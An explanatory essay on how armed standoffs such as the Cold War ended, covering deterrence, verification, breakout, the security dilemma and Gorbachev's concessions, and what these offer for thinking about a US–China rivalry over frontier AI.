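# How armed standoffs ended, and what their endings offer the AI rivalry

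## What is an armed standoff, and why is it hard to leave?

An armed standoff is a lasting confrontation in which each side holds back mainly because it fears how the other would respond. The best-known case is the Cold War between the United States and the Soviet Union. For decades each side kept enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other, and neither attacked. India and Pakistan have been in a smaller standoff since both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Deterrence keeps such a confrontation quiet. It means preventing an act by threatening harm greater than what the act would gain. Like a parking fine, it works only on those who expect the penalty to be enforced.

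Standoffs cost a great deal of money and carry a constant risk of war through accident or misjudgement, so both sides usually have something to gain from leaving. Some rival states have done so by limiting their weapons, giving them up or letting each other's inspectors in, while other such bargains collapsed. This history has drawn new interest because the United States and China now compete over frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI models at a given time. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), for instance, examines decades of nuclear inspections to see what an agreement on AI could borrow from them. Whether the comparison holds is disputed, and the dispute is hard to follow without some older terms.

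### Exit, rollback and arms control

An exit from a standoff is a change that leaves both sides relying less on the threat. France and Germany, which fought three wars between 1870 and 1945, no longer plan their defence against each other. An exit can also be partial, as it was for the United States and Russia, which cut their arsenals deeply after the Cold War but kept thousands of warheads.

Rollback, a narrower term, means that one state abandons a weapons programme it already has, as South Africa did when it took apart its small nuclear arsenal. A state can do this and still remain in a confrontation.

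Arms control is broader than either. The American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin gave the term its broad meaning in a 1961 book. They included any military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, limits the damage if war comes, or lowers the cost of preparing for it. The direct line that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 counts, although it removed no weapons. On this view, arms control may make a standoff safer without ending it. Sokov (2025), in *Lessons Learned and Not Learned from Cold War Arms Control Negotiations*, recalls that the founders of arms control meant it to stabilise mutual deterrence, and that Cold War governments pursued it because they expected their conflict to last for decades. Sokov also argues, against a common view, that rivals can negotiate without trusting each other, since rivals who trusted each other would not need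 a verifiable treaty.

But governments sign arms control agreements for mixed reasons. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes the aims of disarmament, stability and advantage, and finds that policymakers have usually pursued several at once. The Nixon administration did so when it negotiated the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. So an offer to negotiate is, by itself, weak evidence of whether a rival wants to leave the standoff or win it while spending less.

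### Verification, completeness and breakout

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. An auditor does this by comparing a shop's receipts with its bank statements. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) do it by checking that states without nuclear weapons do not turn their nuclear material into bombs. According to Baker, a state first declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then measure the material, compare the buildings with their declared layout and watch the sites.

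Checking that a declaration is complete is much harder than checking that what it lists is correct, because inspectors have to look for something without being told where it is. To find hidden sites, the IAEA relies on tips from national intelligence agencies and on its own limited information. Its early system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, although in each case the weapons programme came to light or ended before it produced a bomb. Iraq came close enough to a bomb that governments rewrote the rules. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest systems that followed, which is encouraging, but a failure becomes known only when somebody finds what the inspectors missed.

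A breakout is a secret or sudden return to a forbidden activity, meant to gain a lead before the other side can respond. Germany did this in stages after the First World War. The Treaty of Versailles banned it from having an air force or conscription, and the victors withdrew their inspectors in the 1920s. In March 1935, Hitler's government announced that it had an air force and was introducing conscription.

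### How standoffs end

A standoff can end in five ways: one side stops competing, both sides accept limits, one side gives up its weapons unilaterally, the two build a joint institution that monitors them both, or they fight.

| How it ends | Case | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| One side stops competing | Soviet Union, late 1980s | Moscow gave up the contest with the West, and the Cold War ended |
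| Both sides accept limits | United States and Soviet Union | Treaties capped or abolished whole classes of missiles, and each side inspected the other |
| One state gives up its weapons alone | South Africa; Libya | Each dismantled a programme of its own, with very different fortunes afterwards |
| The two build a joint institution | Argentina and Brazil | A shared agency inspects the nuclear facilities of both |
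| War | Iraq and the United States, 2003 | Inspections never settled American doubts, and the United States invaded |
| No ending: the bargain collapses | North Korea; the American–Russian treaty on intermediate-range missiles | The parties went back to arming |

The Cold War appears twice because the two processes overlapped, and historians still argue over which mattered more. Iraq fits the definition of a standoff only loosely, since the two sides were so unequal. The AI rivalry has no row because it has not ended.

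### The security dilemma

Rivals can stay in a standoff for decades even when leaving would benefit both sides, partly because of the security dilemma, in which steps one side takes for its own safety make the other less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gave the account that most later work builds on. One of its examples is the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any fleet of that size could also raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies. The British saw a German fleet as a threat to their survival and tended to overlook that German trade and colonies were already at the mercy of the British fleet.

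Jervis starts with Rousseau's story of hunters who surround a stag. If all of them stay at their posts, they eat well. If one runs off after a rabbit, he eats a little and the others go hungry. Every hunter would rather share the stag, but one who merely suspects that a companion will run has reason to run first. States have even more cause to worry, because even a government that sincerely wants peace cannot bind its successors.

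The most important loss here is the one a state suffers if it disarms and its rival does not. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does, but one that could not must act on the first ambiguous sign, and its action then alarms the rival. In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the country's lead was large enough to withstand a Soviet head start, while supporters thought catastrophe would follow if the Russians built the bomb first. Jervis concludes that cooperation is most likely when a state would lose little if the other cheated but a great deal in the long run if cooperation collapsed.

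Misreading makes all of this worse. A British army memorandum of 1903 compared the outcomes if Britain, Russia or both built railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It left out the possibility that neither would build, so it recommended building. In 1949 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, agreed with a senator that only a nation planning aggression had cause to fear the new NATO treaty, a belief that made any Soviet objection look like proof of aggressive plans. Statesmen can also err in the other direction, because they can understand the security dilemma and still not know whether a rival is afraid or aggressive. The British governments of the 1930s, anxious not to repeat the spiral of 1914, treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances.

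### Promises that nobody can enforce

Fear of the other side's motives does not fully explain wars and arms races. Both are costly, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both sides prefer to them, and rivals who fear each other could still negotiate one. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) identifies two main obstacles to such a settlement. States hide their strength and resolve in order to get better terms, so they misjudge one another. They also face the commitment problem, which is the difficulty of trusting a promise that the other side may later gain by breaking. This problem can prevent a settlement even when both sides know each other's aims perfectly.

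Fearon illustrates the problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Without a sheriff to enforce the peace, neither can credibly promise to keep it. Expecting to meet again doesn't help, because a gunslinger who is killed can't retaliate later.

Suppose each side's losses from fighting would equal a tenth of the value of what is at stake, and a state would win 65 per cent of the time if it struck first and 40 per cent if its rival did. The 25-point advantage of striking first exceeds the combined losses of 20 points, so under any division of the stakes at least one side would do better by launching a surprise attack. Fearon doubts that this extreme version has caused many wars, because leaders rarely reason that way even in crises like July 1914. More often, an advantage to striking first narrows the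 range of agreements both sides would accept, which makes it easier for other obstacles to prevent a settlement.

Fearon thinks preventive war, in which a declining state attacks before its rival grows stronger, is more common. Even if the declining state does not fear a later attack, it fears the terms its rival could impose once stronger, and the rival cannot credibly promise now to show restraint then. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) showed that the gunslingers and the declining state face the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. A state that keeps talking instead of striking first shifts power to its opponent by giving it the chance to strike first.

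In Powell's model, when both sides care enough about the future, a declining state prefers to fight a preventive war now if Δ(1 − d) > d, where d is the share of the stakes that fighting would destroy and Δ is the rise in the rival's chance of winning. If war would destroy a fifth of the stakes, the threshold for Δ is 0.2 divided by 0.8, or 0.25. A rival whose chance of victory is about to rise from 40 to 60 per cent can still keep the peace by making concessions. If its chance is about to rise from 40 to 70 per cent, it cannot offer enough, because its promises about later years are not credible. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the same reasoning to a race for superintelligent AI and concludes that there is a significant risk of war before one state gets there.

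Leaving an armed standoff is hard because a state that disarms shifts power to its rival. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused in large part because they did not trust him to stop there, and a war followed that both governments would have preferred to avoid. But in Fearon's model, a rising state may have good reason to limit the sources of its own new strength, since doing so may help it avoid an attack. Arms limits can make that restraint visible.

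### When proof of compliance gives too much away

States often refuse inspections, even though a state that can see its rival's factories does not have to trust its rival's word. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains this refusal by two requirements that any agreement has to meet. Monitoring must reveal enough that cheating would probably come to light, but not so much that the monitoring side would do better to use the information for an attack or an arms build-up of its own. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns where its gates, radars and weak points are. Where no degree of openness meets both requirements, the two sides go on arming, although both would be better off with a deal. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger, 2024) describes the same technical problem of proving compliance without becoming easier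 to spy on.

The severity of the trade-off depends on the weapon. Large, distinctive weapons that take a long time to build, such as warships, are easy to monitor from outside. Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships by treaty without any inspections, since spies and reporters could see a hull on the slipway years before it sailed. The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces. An aircraft factory can switch from airliners to bombers, so a limit would have required inspectors inside the factories, and Britain feared they would discover how little it had in store, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

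Inspections are also riskier for a state with more to hide besides its weapons. They reveal far more where the army runs the relevant plants and the government's survival depends on concealment than where private firms own the plants and a free press reports on most things. Iraq in the 1990s was an extreme example. It obstructed visits to presidential palaces and to the security service that guarded Saddam Hussein, while American agents were supporting plots against him. The United States took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, but by 1996 Iraq was not running a programme to make them.

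Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races they examine account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the trade-off is important if they have diagnosed it correctly. Their evidence is largely what officials said when they turned inspections down, and officials with other motives could have cited espionage as a respectable excuse. Coe and Vaynman themselves report that the Soviet leadership in the 1980s came to think its generals were resisting inspectors mainly to hide waste and incompetence. They interpret this as the leadership revising its estimate of the security risk, but it also gives some support to older writers who blamed domestic politics for the rarity of arms control. The trade-off is probably real in most cases and exaggerated in some, and it is hard to tell which from outside.

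### Small steps and costly signals

Rivals can try to lower these obstacles before they sign anything. In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a method of graduated reciprocal concessions. A government announces a small concession, carries it out on schedule whether or not the rival has promised anything, and invites the rival to respond in whatever way it chooses. If the rival responds, the government makes a somewhat larger concession. It keeps its ability to retaliate throughout, and if the rival tries to exploit it, it gives a limited reply before it resumes making concessions.

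Jervis explains that small steps help because rivals who break a large transaction into many little ones can see at every stage whether the other has cooperated, and lose little if it has not. Each rival also gains little by cheating once, compared with what continued cooperation would bring. Powell reports a similar result from Fearon's earlier formal work on bargaining, in which two states that bargain over territory never fight as long as each small concession changes the military balance only slightly.

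This method has limits. The conceding side in the model gives up one slice after another, and each time yielding is only barely better for it than fighting, so it may avoid war and still lose most of what it had. Some concessions also cannot be sliced, such as Powell's example of a mountain pass, which a side either holds or does not. If a single step shifts the odds by more than the threshold given above (25 points, if war would destroy a fifth of the stakes), peaceful bargaining can fail again. Giving up the last few warheads in an arsenal may well be such a step. A gesture small enough to be safe may also be one that an aggressor would happily make.

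Andrew Kydd, a political scientist, worked on that last problem in a 2000 article and a 2005 book. He argues that a concession reassures when it gives up enough that an expansionist state mostly would not make it, but a state that only wants security would. Two trustworthy states can reassure each other if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. Kydd applied this idea to the concessions that Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev made at the end of the Cold War.

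The effect on a rival's beliefs follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Suppose a government thinks it equally likely that its rival only wants security or that it wants to expand, so the prior is 0.5. The rival now makes a concession that 90 per cent of security-seeking states would make and 20 per cent of expansionist ones. Then:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82

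The government should now be about 82 per cent confident that the rival only wants security. If 80 per cent of expansionist states would have made the same gesture, its confidence would rise only to 53 per cent, and the concession would be nearly worthless as evidence. The result also depends heavily on the government's initial confidence. If it began at 10 per cent, it would reach only about 33 per cent after the strong signal and would still think the rival was more likely than not to be expansionist.

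In practice nobody knows the two percentages. An expansionist government that understands the reasoning will also try to make the concession that looks like a real sacrifice, which raises the 20 per cent. Making a concession is also dangerous for the sender. Offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst about each other, conclude that competition is unavoidable even between states that mean no harm. Others reply that a benign state should always be able to find a signal that involves enough sacrifice to convince but is safe enough to risk. Yoder and Haynes (2020), who remark on how little empirical work exists on this question, tested Kydd's model in the laboratory. Such experiments can show whether people reason as the model assumes, but they cannot reproduce the position of a government that might lose its country through a mistaken concession.

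### How good must detection be?

Even if the two sides reach an agreement, each will still ask whether the other would gain by breaking it. Baker points out that weak verification gives cheats less to fear, tempts honest parties to cheat first in case the other side does, and makes anyone who does cheat harder to stop.

How likely detection must be to deter cheating depends on the stakes. If undetected cheating gains a state 10 units, detected cheating loses it 40, and the probability of detection is q, then cheating gains the state 10(1 − q) − 40q on average, or 10 − 50q. This is negative once q exceeds 0.2, so an inspectorate that would catch one violation in four is good enough. But if the forbidden weapon were worth 100 instead of 10, q would have to exceed 100/140, or about 0.71. This is one reason a ban on all nuclear weapons needs far closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, since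 the first hidden bomb changes much more than the hundred-and-first.

Coe and Vaynman give the general form. A deal without inspections can hold if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here k is the cost of a round of secret arming and λ is the chance that it succeeds. G is what a successful cheat gains over what it would get if the deal broke down. S is the surplus the deal creates, which is the most the other side can offer as a reward, and δ discounts the future. τ is the probability that rivals notice an unfinished effort with their own satellites and spies. The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. The left-hand side is the reward the cheat stands to lose, weighted by the chance of losing it. That chance includes success as well as discovery, because a newly armed state that wants to profit from its strength cannot keep it secret for long.

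Both versions assume that somebody imposes the penalty, which sceptics of arms control deny. NIPP (2026), the National Institute for Public Policy in the United States, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to call out violations and goes on observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The calculation can account for this objection. If only half of all detected violations bring the penalty, and the cheat keeps its gain in the other half, the necessary probability of detection doubles to 0.4. If fewer than one in five do, even perfect detection will not deter. The evidence from some treaties does not support so broad a claim as the institute's, but satellites do little to deter cheating if the government has no plan for responding to the violations they detect.

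A penalty must also come in time to work. The response window is the time between the discovery of a breakout and the moment when it can no longer be answered. If a weapon takes 12 months to complete from the first forbidden step, inspectors need 3 months to notice, and a rival needs 6 months to respond, the response window is 9 months and the rival has 3 to spare. If the breakout takes only 8 months, the window falls to 5, one month less than the rival needs, and the agreement becomes unsafe even though the inspectors detect the breakout just as quickly.

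To combine the two calculations, suppose inspectors have a 5 per cent chance of discovering a breakout in any given month. If a breakout takes 12 months and a response takes 6, discovery is useful only in the first 6 months. The chance of discovery in that time is about 26 per cent, which is enough to deter in the example above. If a breakout takes 8 months, only the first 2 months count, and the chance drops to just under 10 per cent, making cheating worth the risk.

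Coe and Vaynman reach a result that seems to contradict this. They show that if monitoring were perfect and gave away no secrets, a deal would be possible however fast one side could arm and however slowly the other could respond. The slow side would be no worse off than without a deal, because without one its rival would arm in the open. This holds as long as the slow side stays as ready to respond as it would have been with no agreement. Real agreements tend to erode that readiness, because factories close and specialists find other work, so responding takes longer. For AI, the breakout time may shrink from year to year, so the margin between breakout time and response time would have to be recalculated throughout the life of an agreement.

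## How did the Cold War standoff end?

When Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader in March 1985, the Cold War was coming out of one of its worst periods. The two governments had opened talks on intermediate-range missiles in 1981 and on long-range missiles in 1982. In 1983 new American missiles began to arrive in Western Europe, the Soviets broke off the talks, and Moscow apparently mistook a NATO exercise for preparations to attack. Sokov, a former Soviet negotiator, notes that Moscow returned to negotiations in 1985, once the worst of the crisis was over. By the end of 1991 the two sides had scrapped a whole class of missiles, Soviet troops were leaving central Europe, and the Soviet Union had dissolved.

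### Opening the manoeuvres to inspectors

Gorbachev's first moves required little sacrifice from the Soviet Union and had little effect. He suspended nuclear tests in August 1985, but the United States kept testing and the Soviet Union resumed in 1987. In January 1986 he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. According to the National Security Archive (2016), a Washington research group that publishes declassified records, many American officials dismissed the plan as propaganda, although President Ronald Reagan welcomed it. The officials had some reason for doubt, since a government can easily drop such a proposal.

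On 19 September 1986, 35 states reached an agreement in Stockholm that required more of Moscow. A large exercise can hide preparations for a surprise attack, so the agreement made exercises predictable. The *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986), kept by the OSCE, the security organisation that grew out of these talks, required states to give 42 days' notice of any exercise with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. A state could not hold one with more than 75,000 troops unless it had told the others over a year ahead. Any state that doubted another's compliance could demand an inspection, and a team of up to four inspectors had to be let in within 36 hours, even if the inspected state disputed the reasons for the request. No state had to accept more than three inspections a year.

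The agreement required the Soviet Union, which had long refused inspections on its soil, to give up some of its military secrecy. Lundin, in a policy brief for the Toda Peace Institute, says that the military establishments of several countries, not only the Soviet Union's, resisted inspections, and that the few inspections allowed mattered mainly as a breakthrough in principle. Nobody destroyed any weapons under the agreement, and it was politically rather than legally binding, so any party could have walked away from it. But a government that turned inspectors back would have alerted 34 others, which made it difficult to return to secrecy unnoticed.

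### Reykjavik, October 1986

Three weeks later Reagan and Gorbachev met in Iceland and nearly agreed to abolish nuclear weapons. *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006) contains both sides' records of the meeting. Gorbachev offered to halve long-range nuclear weapons and remove intermediate-range missiles from Europe. In return he wanted both sides to stay for ten years in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Reagan was willing to eliminate all ballistic missiles over ten years but insisted on continuing to test his Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to develop missile defences.

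American officials had prepared for a more modest meeting. In its briefing book, the State Department assumed that the best result would be a compromise between 5,500 and 6,400 missile warheads, and a White House expert expected Gorbachev to be coy. But Gorbachev had told his own staff several times that he wanted to eliminate all nuclear weapons.

The talks broke down over SDI. Reagan saw it as insurance against a madman who kept a few missiles after everyone else had given theirs up, much as people might keep gas masks after a ban on chemical weapons. Gorbachev feared that it would carry the arms race into space and prepare the way for a first strike. Reagan offered to share the technology, and Gorbachev answered that the United States would not even share milking machines. Savranskaya and Blanton wonder what would have happened had he accepted. But his refusal is easy to defend, because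 Reagan had little more than two years left in office and could not bind the next president to give a rival the most advanced American weapons technology. This was a very clear case of the commitment problem. Georgy Arbatov, a Soviet adviser, told the American side that its plan required "an exceptional level of trust" and that Moscow could not accept it.

Neither side gave up any weapons at the summit, and both could take back what they had offered, as the United States partly did. A presidential directive of 3 November kept the goal of eliminating ballistic missiles but left out the abolition of all nuclear weapons. Even that narrower goal failed when the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked for large increases in conventional forces to make up for the missiles. Gorbachev, by contrast, was considering a concession. By 30 October he and his foreign minister were discussing with the Politburo, the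 ruling committee of the Communist Party, a position that would allow SDI tests in the air and on the ground, though not in space.

### The missile treaty of 1987

In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting that a deal on intermediate-range missiles had to wait for one on SDI. On 8 December the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The National Security Archive (2019) finds that the Soviet side made most of the bolder proposals in that year's negotiations, including inspections more intrusive than those in the final treaty.

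Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* puts the cuts at 1,846 Soviet missiles and 846 American ones. These figures overstate the Soviet sacrifice, because the treaty removed a more direct threat to the Soviet Union than to the United States. The American missiles in Western Europe could hit the Soviet Union, some of them within minutes, while the Soviet missiles could not reach the American mainland from their bases. Moscow also accepted inspectors at its missile sites, and the next section describes their work.

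This step was harder to reverse than the Stockholm agreement. The two sides destroyed the missiles, and Menzel adds that the treaty banned production and flight tests indefinitely, so a state that wanted such missiles again would have had to restart a production line and test in the open. But either party could leave with six months' notice, and the United States did so in August 2019. A later section covers the treaty's collapse.

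### Cuts without a treaty

Gorbachev hoped to sign a treaty on long-range weapons with Reagan at their Moscow summit in the early summer of 1988. Records published by the National Security Archive (2008) show why he turned to unilateral cuts instead. Reagan's defence advisers moved slowly, and the United States Navy opposed limits on its sea-launched cruise missiles. In June Arbatov suggested that unilateral cuts, in tanks for example, might impress European opinion and speed up a deal with the next American president. The Soviet leadership still planned to cut only if NATO did too, but in late October Gorbachev decided to cut unilaterally. He let only a small circle of advisers discuss the numbers and never put them to the Politburo.

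In *Address by Mikhail Gorbachev at the UN General Assembly Session*, Gorbachev (1988) announced on 7 December that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops within two years, regardless of the negotiations on conventional forces. It would withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them, and reduce its forces in those countries by 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks. (Some accounts give a figure of 10,000 tanks, which includes cuts in the European part of the Soviet Union.) He called "freedom of choice" a universal principle without exceptions, which implied that Soviet troops would no longer keep the governments of Eastern Europe in power.

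The types of forces cut are more revealing than the size of the cuts. The Los Angeles Times' *Pursuing Breathing Space With Unilateral Arms Cuts* estimated that the plan would remove about a tenth of the Soviet troops in the three countries, but more than 40 per cent of the tank divisions stationed in Eastern Europe. Airborne assault and river-crossing units were also to leave. A defensive army can spare these forces more easily than one that plans to invade West Germany, so an expansionist government would have found this concession especially hard to make.

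Sceptics also had reason to doubt the Soviet troop cuts. The Heritage Foundation, in *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement*, noted that the Soviet armed forces numbered about 5.1 million, that the pool of recruits was shrinking anyway, and that the cut would leave Moscow with more than twice as many soldiers as Washington. It also asked whether the soldiers would be cut from combat units or construction brigades. Gorbachev was hiding a figure that would have made the cuts look smaller. He had told the Politburo in November that the country spent more than twice as much as the United States on its military, and that publishing the figure would ruin his new foreign policy.

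The incoming president, George H. W. Bush, told Gorbachev that he needed a little time to review the issues. His national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, thought the speech was largely rhetorical and opposed an early summit. The National Security Archive argues that this caution lost at least a year of possible reductions. Its judgement rests on Soviet records that Bush could not see, and a new government could reasonably want to watch the tanks leave first. But there were already concrete proposals on long-range weapons, and discussing them would have risked very little.

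The cuts were partly reversible, since Moscow could have raised new divisions within a few years. It could also have broken its promise about freedom of choice within a day if it had been willing to use force, and Eastern Europe soon tested whether it was.

### Losing an alliance, 1989–1991

In June 1989 Polish voters heavily defeated the Communist Party, and by September Poland had a prime minister from outside it. Hungary opened its border to the West, the Berlin Wall fell on 9 November, and by the end of the year Communist rule had collapsed or was collapsing across the region. Soviet forces did not intervene, and Gorbachev gave up the buffer that Soviet leaders had held since 1945. This was the largest concession in the whole sequence, and nobody had negotiated it. After Germany united inside NATO in October 1990, he could not have recovered the buffer without a war.

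The treaties that followed settled the military side of a change that had already happened. Talks on conventional forces in Europe had produced no agreement for more than a decade. On 19 November 1990, NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, or CFE Treaty, which allowed each alliance 20,000 tanks and 20,000 pieces of artillery between the Atlantic and the Urals. The Soviet side had more of both, so equal limits required it to cut much more. The Soviet Union also had to share its side's allowance with allies that were leaving the Warsaw Pact, which dissolved in July 1991. Destroying thousands of tanks took years, and rebuilding them would have taken longer, although a party could withdraw from this treaty as well.

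Bush and Gorbachev signed START I, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, on 31 July 1991. It limited each country to 6,000 warheads, by the treaty's counting rules, on no more than 1,600 missiles and bombers. The treaty's burden fell fairly evenly on the two countries. START I made deterrence cheaper and easier to monitor but didn't end it, because both kept more than enough warheads to destroy each other.

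Three weeks later Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev and failed. Washington worried about who controlled the thousands of small nuclear weapons scattered across a disintegrating country. On 27 September 1991 Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its short-range, ground-launched nuclear weapons from abroad and remove tactical ones from its surface ships. He asked Moscow to do the same, and Gorbachev replied on 5 October with comparable cuts. The National Security Archive (2016) notes in a separate collection that Bush was taking up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier. Koch reports in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* that the American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, the fastest large reduction in its history.

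The cuts of autumn 1991 were fast because they left out everything that makes treaties slow. Sokov and Potter (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, recommend the method for times when no treaty could pass a legislature, since a president can order such cuts alone. Corin notes in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* that the promises were not legally binding and that neither side could verify them. A later president could reverse them with another order. The cuts were also easy for Bush to make, because the weapons he gave up were meant for a land war in Germany that had become very unlikely. Autumn 1991 is weak evidence that parallel cuts work between healthy rivals.

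### Why did the concessions begin in 1986?

Historians and political scientists disagree about what drove these moves. The United States had been applying pressure since the late 1970s and the Soviet economy had been slowing since the 1960s, so a satisfactory explanation has to show why Moscow began making concessions between 1986 and 1988 rather than earlier.

Economic decline is the best-documented explanation. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) show in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* that Soviet growth, already falling, worsened sharply in the mid-1970s. Over the decade before Gorbachev took office, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster. Even at its peak relative to the American economy, in 1970, the Soviet economy was only 57 per cent as large, and that estimate is probably too high. Defence took 15 to 20 per cent of Soviet output, at least four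 times the American share. Meanwhile, Western firms were pooling research and spreading production across borders, and the Soviet bloc was shut out of this. In 1987 the Soviet Union made 51,000 personal computers and the United States more than 8.6 million. Brooks and Wohlforth think this explains why Moscow did not concentrate its resources on a crash programme, as it had in the 1950s.

They also explain why the concessions came so long after decline began. Leaders need several years of bad figures before they recognise a trend, and Politburo transcripts from 1980 onwards are full of worry. Leonid Brezhnev's government had already capped the growth of military spending and privately ruled out invading Poland. Gorbachev at first reversed the cap, planned for higher military spending from 1986 to 1990 and escalated the war in Afghanistan, because he expected faster growth to pay for it. That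 growth did not come, and the budget deficit rose from 2.4 per cent of output in 1986 to 8.8 per cent in 1988, the year he turned to unilateral cuts.

This account fits December 1988 very well but 1986 rather badly. Moscow accepted inspections at Stockholm and made its offers at Reykjavik while its defence budget was still growing, and it signed the INF Treaty before the plan for faster growth had clearly failed. Brooks and Wohlforth say that Gorbachev's proposals became truly radical only from 1988, but the private instructions he gave before Reykjavik were already radical. In their defence, the early concessions gave up little, and Gorbachev was warning the Politburo in October 1986 that another round of the arms race was "beyond our capabilities". Their argument is weaker on the crisis of 1988, which Gorbachev partly caused. Another leader in the same declining country might have avoided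 that deficit, or reached it later.

A second group of scholars gives more weight to ideas. In Brooks and Wohlforth's summary of this literature, Robert English argues that part of the Soviet elite had come to see its country as belonging with the West, while Matthew Evangelista and Thomas Risse stress networks of experts who carried new concepts of security across borders. There is some support for this view in the records of 1988, which show that Arbatov proposed unilateral cuts months before Gorbachev adopted them. There is also some support in a failed forecast by Douglas MacEachin, the CIA's chief Soviet analyst. On the day of the UN speech, he told a Senate committee that economic pressure would force Gorbachev to cut the military's share of resources. He was right about the direction, but he called the story of very large cuts "plausible but totally unfounded" while Gorbachev was announcing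 them.

Ideas alone do not explain the timing either, because many of them were circulating well before Gorbachev took power in 1985. An essay in Russia in Global Affairs calls him the most important precipitating cause, and this seems right for 1986 and 1987. Brooks and Wohlforth would reply that his conservative rivals also wanted to cut the costs of empire, so another leader would have retreated too. That is plausible for the political leadership but more doubtful for the armed forces. Evangelista is sceptical that they supported the start of reform, and the secrecy around the 1988 figures suggests that Gorbachev did not count on their support.

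American pressure raised the cost of staying in the contest, which matters to the economic argument, but it cannot explain by itself why Moscow gave way when it did. The INF Treaty is some evidence that pressure worked, because it was close to what Reagan had proposed in 1981 and Moscow had refused. But the pressure was strongest in 1983, and Moscow responded first by walking out of the talks and later by planning more military spending. SDI, the American programme Moscow feared most, blocked agreement at Reykjavik, and Soviet scientists had told Gorbachev that cheap decoys and extra warheads would defeat it.

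The political scientist Nicholas Wheeler explains the ending by trust between the leaders, emphasizing what Reagan and Gorbachev learned about each other face to face. But the order of events fits poorly with trust as a cause of the first concessions. Arbatov said in October 1986 that the necessary trust was missing, and two days after the summit Gorbachev told the Politburo that Reagan had a "caveman outlook", although he may have been playing to his audience. The largest unilateral cut came just as Reagan, whom Gorbachev had come to know, was handing over to a more suspicious team. Trust probably had more effect on the American side, by making Reagan willing to sign agreements with a country he had called an evil empire.

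The most defensible reading combines these explanations. Decline made some retreat likely during the 1980s. The change of leader explains why the retreat started in 1986 and took the form of disarmament, and the financial crisis explains why it became a rush after 1988.

### A negotiated exit or one side's withdrawal?

The Soviet Union gave up more than the West, although the treaties give the impression of a bargain. It destroyed more missiles, made the first large cuts in troops, and lost its allies. Brooks and Wohlforth describe how its aims became more modest. Gorbachev at first wanted to shift the contest onto better terms. After 1988 he made concessions in the hope that the West would match them and that both alliances would dissolve. By 1991 he had accepted that the Warsaw Pact would dissolve while NATO survived.

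Gorbachev did win real concessions through negotiation, such as the removal of the American missiles in Europe, and START I bound both countries. If the National Security Archive is right about 1989, Washington passed up a more balanced ending. But a side that expects its rival to keep conceding has little reason to offer anything in return, and that expectation may usually produce the kind of hesitation Washington showed in 1989.

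The Cold War ended while the Soviet Union was in decline, so it is a poor model for two rivals who both expect to gain ground. Decline need not lead to a peaceful retreat. Brooks and Wohlforth compare the Soviet Union with Britain before 1914, which also responded to decline by cutting commitments and seeking better relations with Germany, yet was at war with Germany within a few years. They suggest that Moscow could take the risk partly because its nuclear arsenal left it a margin of safety. In Jervis's terms, the Soviet Union would have survived being cheated, so it could give up tanks and allies without fearing invasion. A state that had to give up what protected it would face a harder choice. Governments have also noticed that the Soviet government fell after taking the risk, and a leader who wants to stay in power may draw the opposite lesson from the one arms controllers draw.

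### What negotiators learned, and what they forgot

Even if political change in Moscow was the main cause, Sokov thinks the years of talks before it were essential. By his count, the two countries were negotiating for all but about five years between 1969 and 1991, but for only about five years between 1992 and 2025. Long talks let each side find out what the other was worried about. More than once during the START negotiations, one delegation rejected a proposal because the other had misunderstood its concerns, and further discussion produced a version both could accept.

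Deadlocked talks can also suddenly become useful. Diplomats had discussed a nuclear test ban since the late 1950s with no prospect of agreement, and after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 they turned that work into a treaty within months. When the talks on conventional forces in Europe stalled, the parties wrote a new mandate in the 1980s that led to the CFE Treaty. The record of 1986 to 1991 partly supports Sokov. Negotiations provided forums where Gorbachev's concessions could quickly become binding, though they did not cause those concessions.

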